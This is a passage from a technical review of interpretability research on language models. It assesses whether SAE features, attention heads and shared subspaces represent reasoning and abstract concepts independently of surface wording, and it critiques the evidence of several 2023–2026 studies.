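Candidate features that did not respond to the insertions went on to a second test, with at most 20 per configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the tokens and texts that most activated a feature to generate a hypothesis about the pattern it detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was a text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its highest activation on reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that normally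 activated the feature. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each.

Across the 22 configurations, 623 candidates did not respond to the insertions, though some features appear in more than one configuration. Gemini examined 374 of them and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. When a configuration had more than 20 such candidates, Ma and colleagues chose at random which ones to examine, so Gemini would probably have classified few, if any, of the remaining 249 as genuine.

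In one of the convincing examples, a feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on reasoning that splits a task into parts, such as multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. It was also active on a text about ironing shirts and pressing the collars "separately", but not on reasoning paraphrased without such words.

Other examples are less clear. One supposedly non-reasoning text is a plan for a book review that includes the sentence "First, I need to identify the author's objectives." Planning an analysis is arguably a form of reasoning. Another feature was active when a narrator worked out how many stickers Jane had left, but not when a paraphrase explained the same subtraction impersonally. The paraphrase removes the narrator who decides what to do next, so a feature for planning might reasonably become inactive.

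We also don't know whether any feature could pass this test. Gemini gets many attempts, needs only three successes of each kind, and makes the final classification itself. Running the same search on a feature already known to be abstract, such as one that responds to a concept in several languages, would show how strict the test is.

In the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 candidate features from the maths collection and the top 100 from the general-question collection had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists, so most candidates are probably specific to one kind of text.

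A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another, though they describe the changes in accuracy as minimal. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general.

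The team doesn't rule out that reasoning involves many features at once, or features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The results apply to individual features picked by comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones.

### How common word features are and whether models need them

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal Anthropic publication from June, call many SAE features "boring" because they concern syntax or specific tokens. They give no figure, and any estimate depends on how such features are defined. Dooms and Wilhelm, for example, count features that mainly reconstruct common tokens and estimate 35–45%.

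*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition. One complete word and its variants must account for at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activate the feature most, and the second-highest activation must be at least 30% below the highest. Only 364 of GPT-2 small's nearly 295,000 SAE features met this definition, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Features that respond to exactly one word are therefore rare, even if many features respond mainly to a few common words.

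To test whether models need such features, the team removed them one at a time in seven combinations of model and SAE. It selected them by a different rule, based on how closely a feature's direction matches a token's embedding. In 178 of 208 layers, removing these features lowered their token's score more than removing comparable features did. Most effects were small, however. Removal changed the token's score by more than 0.1 for only 13% of content-noun features, compared with 58% of digit features.

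In Gemma-2-2B, removing features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in the first quarter, but early removals disrupted the following layers more. A feature can therefore be tied to a single word and still take part in the computation.

The results also depend on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value after 91% of removals with one set of SAEs, but after only 68% with another. Ma and colleagues might likewise get different results with new SAEs trained on the same models.

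A word feature can reflect either the current input word or the word the model is about to produce. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separated the two by comparing each feature's input weights with the token embeddings and its output weights with the unembedding matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognise related input words were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that promote related output words were rare in early layers but made up more than half of the features in the last layer.

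Liu and Deng then removed word-promoting features from Llama and Gemma-2-9B, using the text on which each feature was most active. Depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar-sized features without a clear set of words. Cho, Wu and colleagues found much smaller effects, probably because they averaged over all positions where a feature was active.

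### SAEs that separate or dilute token identity

Dooms and Wilhelm changed the SAE itself so that its features would not have to encode the current token. Their tokenized SAE, first presented at a workshop in 2024, adds a lookup table with one learned vector for each vocabulary item:

$$\hat a_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a_t) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The table supplies a first guess that depends only on the token $t$, so the features $f(a_t)$ need to represent only what the context adds. The table is initialized from the model's activation for each token without any context.

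In GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as standard ones with about 25% fewer active features. When the model read single tokens without context, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any of them. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm treat this rating as preliminary because the sample is small.

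The table is of limited help because it covers only the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70% of the features in one standard SAE reconstruct common word pairs. Some of the patterns behind the supposed reasoning features, such as "Let's break down", also span several tokens.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes replacing some input tokens with a special token before the model reads the text. This changes the context of the surrounding words and breaks up tokens that usually occur together, which should make the sparse autoencoder less likely to replace a broad feature with a narrow one.

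Another approach is to average the activations over many positions. Individual words change from one position to the next, while the topic and tone often persist, so the average contains less information about any one word. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation.

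In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The team chose its examples by hand, but it also used another language model to compare the features on a set of turns. That model chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of the whole turn 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were worse for telling the turn apart from nine others (74% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often contain specific words from the text.

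Averaging also loses information about where in the turn something happened. To keep both kinds of information, Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and all of them must reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's 0.162.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over chunks of ordinary text and tested the resulting SAEs directly on reasoning. They split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained one SAE to reconstruct a chunk's average activation and another to predict the neighbouring chunk's average. Predicting the neighbour should favour information that carries over between passages, such as the topic, over the exact wording.

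In a random sample of 1,000 features from the SAE that reconstructs its own chunk, 34.8% represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. The team then searched each SAE for a feature that detects backtracking, or revising a plan. When they removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages but kept the change of plan, the chunk-level feature still detected backtracking in 66% of the passages. The features from two token-level SAEs detected it in less than 5%.

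This is the best evidence here that an SAE feature can recognise a kind of reasoning without its usual words. But the feature missed a third of the passages, and the team highlights only backtracking out of five kinds of reasoning. A token-level SAE also did best on the original passages, which still contained the cue words.

In this test and in the insertion and paraphrase tests, the model reads finished text, so a feature that activates on backtracking may represent what the text is about rather than how the model itself reasons. A better test of whether these features are part of the model's own reasoning would be to measure them while it solves problems and remove them just before it revises a plan.

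### The case for features aligned with words

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the direction for a word and the direction for its meaning in context should be the same. On this view, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" share a direction, so an SAE feature aligned with the word "France" may well represent the concept of France.

Their argument starts from the fact that attention heads and the unembedding matrix read activations by multiplying them by a fixed matrix. Suppose a later component reads a property from the activation $h(c)$ in context $c$ as

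$$o(c) = w \cdot h(c)$$

All contexts in which the property has the same value must then give the same result, so the relevant information lies along a direction that does not depend on the context. Saurez and colleagues add that the token "France" expresses the concept most directly, and conclude that its activation must point in that direction.

A shared direction exists almost by definition, because the argument assumes that one linear readout works in every context. The claim about the token's own activation is much stronger. That activation also has to represent spelling, grammar and position, so only part of it can point in the concept's direction.

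The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In Llama 3 8B, the team compared each attention head's output for a class word, such as "France", with its average output for descriptions that never use the word. The output for the class word was more similar to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the set of classes. With only the class words as a reference, the best head identified the right animal group 84% of the time and the right emotion 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for both. Picking the best of many heads somewhat inflates the results.

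The team also trained SAEs on the descriptions alone. For four animal groups, the class word and the descriptions shared 15 to 25 of their 32 main features. Any two texts about animals probably share some features, so it would help to know how many features "fish" shares with descriptions of birds.

If this argument also applies to reasoning, a feature for drawing conclusions should respond to an inserted "therefore", and that response would not show that the feature is superficial. The feature should also respond to a conclusion stated without "therefore", which a paraphrase test can check. But Ma and colleagues paraphrased texts only for candidates that had not responded to insertions, so they may have excluded the features that Saurez and colleagues would consider most promising without testing them on paraphrases.

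The comparison between "France" and "therefore" has limits. "France" names the concept it expresses, while a cue like "wait" doesn't name backtracking and has many other uses. Saurez and colleagues tested categories such as countries, animals and emotions, not steps of reasoning. They also note that their argument may not cover features that affect where an attention head attends. Running the paraphrase test on every candidate, including those that responded to inserted words, would show whether any also activate on reasoning that lacks those words.

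## Representations that stay the same when the words change

Ma and colleagues paraphrased texts to test features they had already chosen. Other researchers start with the substitution test: they fix a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and look for something inside the model that stays the same across many different words. This works only for tasks the researchers thought of in advance, whereas clustering can group predictions that nobody had named.

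### Function vectors

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it should continue with "slow". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that pass information about which task to perform to later layers.

They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over tasks and prompts:

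$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. The function vector for a task is the sum of these averages over the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the sum covers 10 of the 448 heads.

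To test the vector, researchers added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that contained a word but no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only words the model gets right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word "x", it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

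The vector therefore passes an intervention test on new words. This result is weaker evidence that the heads' outputs don't depend on the words, because averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. The vector would contain little about individual words even if each head's output depended strongly on them.

More than one set of heads can work. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) picks the heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual output. On one task, its ten heads included only two of the ten that patching picked, but the sum of their outputs scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the patching heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors tend to appear only at the colon before an answer.

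### Heads that ignore the question format

A multiple-choice question about antonyms involves the same relation as "hot: cold", although the model has to answer with a letter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define an invariant representation $f$ of a concept as one for which

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$ that expresses the concept and every change $t$ that preserves it, such as a change of language or format. Function vectors don't meet this definition. In a larger study, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared them with vectors built from heads chosen for their invariance.

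The larger study used 1,050 prompts covering seven concepts, including antonyms, categories and past tenses. Each concept appeared in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple choice. For each head, the team computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, and used a rank correlation $\rho$ to compare these similarities with a list of which pairs share a concept:

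$$\text{score}(h) = \rho\big(\cos(a_h(p_i), a_h(p_j)),\; \mathbb{1}[\text{$p_i$ and $p_j$ share a concept}]\big)$$

Suppose there are four prompts, with one on antonyms and one on categories in each of two formats. Two of the six possible pairs share a concept. A head scores 1 if its similarity is 0.9 for those two pairs and 0.1 for the rest. It scores −0.5 if its similarity is instead 0.9 for the two pairs that share a format and 0.1 for the rest.

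A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same format type had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different concepts. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors from prompts of the same format type but different concepts had an average similarity of 0.55, so they retain some trace of the format too. As expected, they depend less on the format than function vectors do, because the team selected their heads for this property.

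The more informative result is that the two methods pick different heads. This table shows how many heads appear in both top lists, along with the number I would expect if the rankings were unrelated:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
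| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the most causal effect are clearly not the most invariant ones, since the two top-five lists share no heads. But these models have hundreds or thousands of heads, so even unrelated rankings would almost never share one in the top five, and the lack of overlap isn't evidence that causal effect and invariance exclude each other. In the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give, perhaps partly because both kinds of head are common in similar layers.

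### Steering with the two kinds of vector

The team then added each vector to prompts that mixed two tasks, antonyms and translation into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
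|---|---|---|
| English antonyms | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French antonyms | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice antonyms | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector encodes the prompt's format as well as the task. From French prompts it promotes what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", and from multiple-choice prompts it promotes the bracket that comes before the answer letter. The concept vector promotes "sweet" each time. In Spanish prompts, a concept vector from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym, so it doesn't simply stand for "English antonym".

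The "salty" example is favourable because the team chose the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. In the 2025 study, which used fixed settings, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. Concept vectors also need the task to be in the prompt already. Without any examples, Llama 3.1 70B reached 2% accuracy with concept vectors, compared with 58% with function vectors.

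Patching normally copies activations between prompts of the same format, which might favour format-specific heads. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations, the five most effective heads included at least one function-vector head and no concept-vector heads. The strongest head raised the right answer's probability by 0.23 when they patched from multiple-choice prompts into English ones, while the largest effect in the opposite direction was 0.02.

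Attention heads can have a similar effect across formats even when their outputs are nearly perpendicular. Later layers may read a small shared part of the output that barely affects the cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two representations share nothing the model uses.

The team suggests that the concept heads might detect a task that the function-vector heads then carry out, or that they might be a backup for those heads. Removing the concept heads, alone and together with the function-vector heads, would help decide between these explanations. If the concept heads are a backup, removing them should matter mainly when the function-vector heads are also gone.

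A model can also perform a task for which this method finds no invariant heads. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B was 98% accurate at naming the previous or next item in familiar lists, but the best head scored only 0.16 for "previous" and "next", compared with 0.75 for word relations such as antonyms. Similarities rarely tie, so by my calculation even a perfect head could score only about 0.87 for "previous" and "next" and 0.82 for the three word relations.

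The model may rely on lists it learned in training, such as the alphabet. When it had to give the next letter of an alphabet written in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 35% to 10% if two letters were out of place, and to zero if ten were. Opiełka and colleagues note that the model could still represent "next" in a nonlinear way that their method can't detect.

### Symbols with a new meaning in every sequence

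Antonym prompts use words whose meanings the model has already learned. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *In-Context Algebra* by training a small transformer on symbols whose meaning changes from one sequence to the next.

The sequences consist of facts about finite groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. By the cancellation law, combining an element with two different elements always gives two different results. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group when the operation is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 4, and 0 is the identity.

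Suppose one sequence writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 as m, k, t and r, without telling the model:

$$km = k, \quad kt = r, \quad rk = m, \quad kk = \;?$$

The fact $kk$ hasn't appeared before, so the model can't copy the answer. The first fact shows that m is the identity, but that doesn't help because m isn't in the question. The model can still eliminate answers. Since $km = k$, the cancellation law rules out k for $kk$. In the same way, $kt = r$ rules out r and $rk = m$ rules out m. Of the four symbols seen so far, only t is left, which is correct because k stands for 1 and t stands for 2.

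This assumes that the group has no other elements. The same three facts also hold in a group of five elements, where the answer would be a symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Longer sequences reduce this problem, and the team trained on sequences of 200 facts.

If we rename the symbols consistently, every step stays the same. In another sequence, k could be the identity, so a model that attached a fixed meaning to k would do badly. The task therefore applies both the substitution test and the context test to the model's answers.

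Correct answers don't reveal the method, though. If the question were $mt$ and the sequence already contained $mt = t$, the model could either copy t or use the fact that m is the identity. The team therefore built sequences that isolate five strategies, for example by removing any fact that the model could copy:

| Strategy | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100% | 100% |
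| Copy the fact with its two inputs reversed | 98% | 99% |
| Use the identity | 99% | 100% |
| Eliminate answers by cancellation | 97% | 92% |
| Chain several facts together | 60% | 57% |

The model (four layers with eight heads each) seems to have learned the first four strategies but only partly learned the last. It also reached near-perfect accuracy on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training.

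### How the algebra model finds its answers

One head in the last layer does most of the copying. Patching its output from a sequence where copying works into one where it doesn't raised the right answer's probability by 0.91 on average, while no other head exceeded 0.08. The head attends to the answer in the earlier fact and promotes that symbol, even if the team inserted a wrong answer there. It also copies from facts with the inputs reversed, which gives wrong answers in groups where the order of the inputs matters.

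In identity questions, one head promotes both symbols in the question, and the copying head suppresses whichever symbol earlier facts have shown to be the identity. For $mt$, where m is the identity, this leaves t. The copying head thus promotes a symbol when it copies but suppresses one here. A feature that records only how strongly a head attends, like those of Kerce, could miss this difference.

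The team found a direction in the last layer's attention output that separates questions containing the identity from all others, whichever symbols and group they involve. When they moved an ordinary question along this direction, the model gave both symbols in the question nearly equal scores. Then adding a false fact that made one symbol look like the identity lowered that symbol's score. The direction passes all three tests, at least within this task.

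For cancellation, the team looked for two parts of the same activation, one holding the group's symbols and one holding the symbols the facts have ruled out. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace for the group's symbols, so that replacing only this part with its value from another sequence would make the model answer with that sequence's group symbols, minus those ruled out in the original. The model gave the expected answer 99.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the two parts can be separated, though the team optimised the subspace for exactly this result.

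These subspaces have to contain particular symbols, so their values change when the symbols do, but the procedure of removing one set from another stays the same. Opiełka and colleagues draw a similar distinction between invariance, where a representation stays the same when the input changes, and equivariance, where it changes in a corresponding way. A strict substitution test would reject an equivariant representation even if it were part of a computation that works for any symbols.

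The model can't solve the training task without such a computation, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary language models rely on one. Ordinary models do face similar problems when a prompt defines new labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label pleasant experiences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". It describes heads that work like induction heads but match examples by class instead of matching repeated tokens.

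### Ordinary text without fixed words

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, had earlier removed fixed meanings from ordinary text. They gave every token a new random embedding in each training sequence and used the same random vectors for the output. Averaged over these random vectors, the model must give a text the same probability after any consistent swap of symbols $\pi$:

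$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p(\pi(x_1), \ldots, \pi(x_n))$$

For example, "A big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally likely. The model's predictions therefore pass a substitution test for any text, without anyone having to choose a task.

Removing token identity from the embeddings is not enough to keep it out of the activations. Huang and colleagues replaced the letters of English texts with a cipher and trained a small network to read the original letters from the model's last layer. Near the end of 512-character sequences, the small network recovered the cipher key with 99.6% accuracy. The model had inferred from context which symbol stood for which letter, presumably because predicting English requires this.

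After 511 characters of context, the model had a per-character perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model (lower is better). But it looked up values in a table of random symbols with 92% accuracy, compared with 49% for the standard model. Huang and colleagues consider the restriction too strong for most practical uses, since a prompt would have to define every word it needs.

### Abstract rules in pretrained models

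*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretrained models can apply rules to arbitrary tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. After the ABA examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model should complete "ks ixe" with "ks". Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

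The team proposes that three kinds of attention head do this. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in an example and mark the last one as A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether A or B comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token in the unfinished line that matches the predicted letter.

The main causal test uses pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

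| Rule | Example | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat | pen cup | pen |
| ABB | dog cat cat | cup pen | pen |

Both examples end in "cat", and the answer to both prompts is "pen". If a head carried only one of these tokens, patching its output from the second prompt into the first would change nothing. If it carries the role B, the model should switch to "cup", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Patching caused this switch in early layers at the last token of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the team used pairs that had the same rule but swapped the tokens in the unfinished line.

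Across 13 models and three tasks, the evidence was consistent in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and weaker in GPT-2. In Llama 3 70B, removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the right answer's probability to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were removed. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads depended mostly on the role but also retained some information about the token's identity.

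The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 across heads, compared with 0.13 between symbolic induction and ordinary induction. This is compatible with the finding that function vectors depend on the format, because Yang and colleagues changed only the tokens within a fixed layout, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the language and the type of question. A head can ignore one kind of change and respond to the other, so calling a head invariant means little without specifying what changed.

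Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three model families, even when the prompt had too few examples for the model to do well. Adding a function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. Another version of the study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, also reports that patches to the induction stage work between prompts that share no tokens. This patching combines the substitution test with an intervention and avoids the averaging that makes function vectors hard to interpret.

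### When training produces invariance

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules to see when an invariant representation appears. They computed the average activation at the last token of the example under each rule, then added the difference between these averages to the model's activations on a new prompt. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the other rule's answer.

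When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The models with a 100-token vocabulary therefore solved new prompts without the representation this test detects. They developed it too with further training, or with ten rules instead of two.

In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted each token to one role during training. The models were still almost always right on new prompts of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. With a vocabulary of 100, these models failed when the tokens swapped roles. Ordinary test prompts could not have revealed the problem, because they kept each token in the role it had during training.

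These small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the activation at the last position. A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. Models can therefore pass the same test with different mechanisms, and we can't tell which mechanism a model uses just by finding an invariant representation in it.

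## Subspaces shared by independently trained models

Todd, Opiełka and their colleagues changed the words in a prompt and looked for what stayed the same inside one model. Another approach is to train several transformers on the same task from different random starting weights and look for what they have in common. Anything they share is more likely to be part of the computation than an accident of one training run.

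In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for a small subspace of a model's activations that holds everything needed for the task. A subspace is the set of points that a few directions span, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.

### The same computation in different coordinates

Suppose two models with four-dimensional activations both count from 0 to 3 and then start again:

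| Count | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |

Model 1 uses its first two coordinates and model 2 its last two, so their activations for the same count have a cosine similarity of 0. But one matrix $V$ converts model 1's pair of numbers into model 2's. If model 1 counts up by applying the matrix $A$, model 2 does so by applying $B$:

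$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = VAV^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $A$ and $B$ differ, but both matrices have eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, because a change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues. These eigenvalues correspond to a quarter turn, which returns to the start after four steps. They therefore describe the counting regardless of where a model stores the count.

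### Extracting a core

Schiffman's method, algorithmic core extraction (ACE), looks for directions that are both active and relevant. Activations vary along an active direction from one input to the next, and small changes along a relevant direction alter the output. Let each row of $H$ be the activation on one input, minus the mean, and let the rows of $J$ be the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to the activation. ACE computes a singular value decomposition and keeps the $r$ strongest components:

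$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma W^\top, \qquad \text{core} = \text{span}(H^\top U_r)$$

Each entry of $HJ^\top$ is the dot product of an activation and a gradient, so a direction contributes only if it appears in both. Suppose model 1's third coordinate also jumped between −10 and 10, independently of the count, and no output depended on it. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance alone, would rank that coordinate first, but ACE would exclude it.

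Schiffman then tests the core by ablation. If $P$ projects an activation $h$ onto the core, the core is sufficient if the model still performs well with $Ph$ in place of $h$, and necessary if performance falls to about chance with $h - Ph$. The last step fits a matrix that describes how the state inside the core changes, like $A$ in the example. These are the results for four tasks:

| Task | Models | Core dimensions | Core only | Core removed | Agreement between models |
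|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a four-token sequence | 3 | 3 of 64 | 75% accuracy | 24–26% | Canonical correlations of 0.93 or more |
| Add modulo 53 | 3 | About 15 of 128 | Normal accuracy | Near chance | All use rotations, but at different speeds |
| Match verb to subject | 6 | 1 of 768–5,120 | AUROC 0.92–1.00 | 0.10–0.24 | Correlations of 0.62–0.97 |
| Complete the sentence about Mary and John | 6 | 16–143, at two positions | AUROC above 0.99 | 0.53–0.69 | One model's fitted matrix works in others |

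### Cores in small models

In the first task, each token repeats with a probability of 75% and is otherwise followed by the next token in a fixed cycle. The three cores lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, at angles of 76° to 89°. But canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates that match best between two models, gives correlations of 0.93 to 0.999. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished the cores (0.95) from random subspaces (0.16).

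The fitted matrices also have nearly the same eigenvalues as the process that generated the sequences. But the core here may encode only the identity of the current token. The next token depends only on the current one, so predicting it requires only knowing which of the four tokens is current. Four points span three dimensions once we subtract their mean, and the core has three dimensions. Token identity would also explain the eigenvalues, because the transition probabilities in the data determine the best linear prediction of the next token's label from the current one, whatever the model does with the label.

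Addition modulo 53, which keeps only the remainder after division by 53, is a better test because the answer is usually neither of the tokens the model reads. The models first memorised their training examples, then began to get new sums right around epoch 800. Without needing to guess the algorithm in advance, Schiffman fitted a matrix that maps the average activation for each answer to the average for the next. At epoch 800 its eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so the matrix had become a set of rotations, and it also predicted steps that Schiffman had left out of the fit.

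With further training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew to about 60 dimensions and the number of rotations approached its maximum of 26. Schiffman sees this as redundancy, but the number of rotations means little in a core that large. For any 53 points that span 52 dimensions, there is a matrix that maps each one to the next in a cycle, and this matrix contains all 26 rotations even if the points are arbitrary labels for the answers.

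### Cores in language models

The six language models range in size from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and some also differ in architecture and training data. Finding a shared core among them would therefore be more surprising than finding one among reruns of a single model.

For subject-verb agreement, Schiffman used prompts like "The key to the cabinets" and took the gradient of the scores for "are" and "were" minus those for "is" and "was". One late-layer direction was enough in every model. In one model, reversing the activation along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman reversed the activation during text generation, one model also wrote "artificial intelligence have". "Have" was not among the four verbs used to define the direction, so the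 direction seems to represent grammatical number more generally.

Removing the direction pushed the AUROC well below 0.5. The second noun in these prompts has the opposite number to the subject, so the models were probably making the verb agree with "cabinets" instead. If so, the rest of the activation still contains information about number. Some correlation between models is inevitable, since any two models that handle agreement will separate singular from plural subjects. Schiffman reports that the correlations stayed positive after accounting for the number of both nouns.

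For the sentence about Mary and John, a core at the final token was sufficient but not necessary. Removing it left the AUROC between 0.80 and 1.00, so the models could still identify the name without it. Schiffman therefore added a second core at the repeated name and fitted a matrix for each model to predict the final-token core from it. When Schiffman replaced the core at the repeated name with the one from a prompt with the opposite answer, each model's own matrix predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change at the final token. A matrix from another model predicted 60%, but about 0% when Schiffman shuffled the prompts used to align the models. This transfer between models is the study's best evidence that they share a computation, because the matrix describes how one internal state leads to another.

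### Models that differ by a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asked whether SAE features also carry over between training runs. McCann trained a separate SAE on each of several runs of a tiny two-layer transformer that checks brackets, and on each of nine runs of Pythia-70M. McCann then compared the directions that the SAEs' features write, the usual test of whether two models share features. In the tiny model's later layers, at least 98% of features had a counterpart in the other model with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.89.

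By that score the features look almost universal. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another model's activations, the explained variance was negative at every internal layer of the tiny model, which is worse than always predicting the mean. McCann then fitted a single rotation (or reflection):

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|X_2 O - X_1\|_F$$

The rows of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two models' activations on the same inputs. After the rotation, the SAE's explained variance in the tiny model came within 0.025 of its value without switching models. In Pythia-70M, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

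The similarity score didn't reveal the problem because it covers only the directions the SAE writes. An SAE also has to read its features from the activations, and it fails if the other model stores them elsewhere. In the counting example, an encoder that reads the first two coordinates would get only zeros in model 2.

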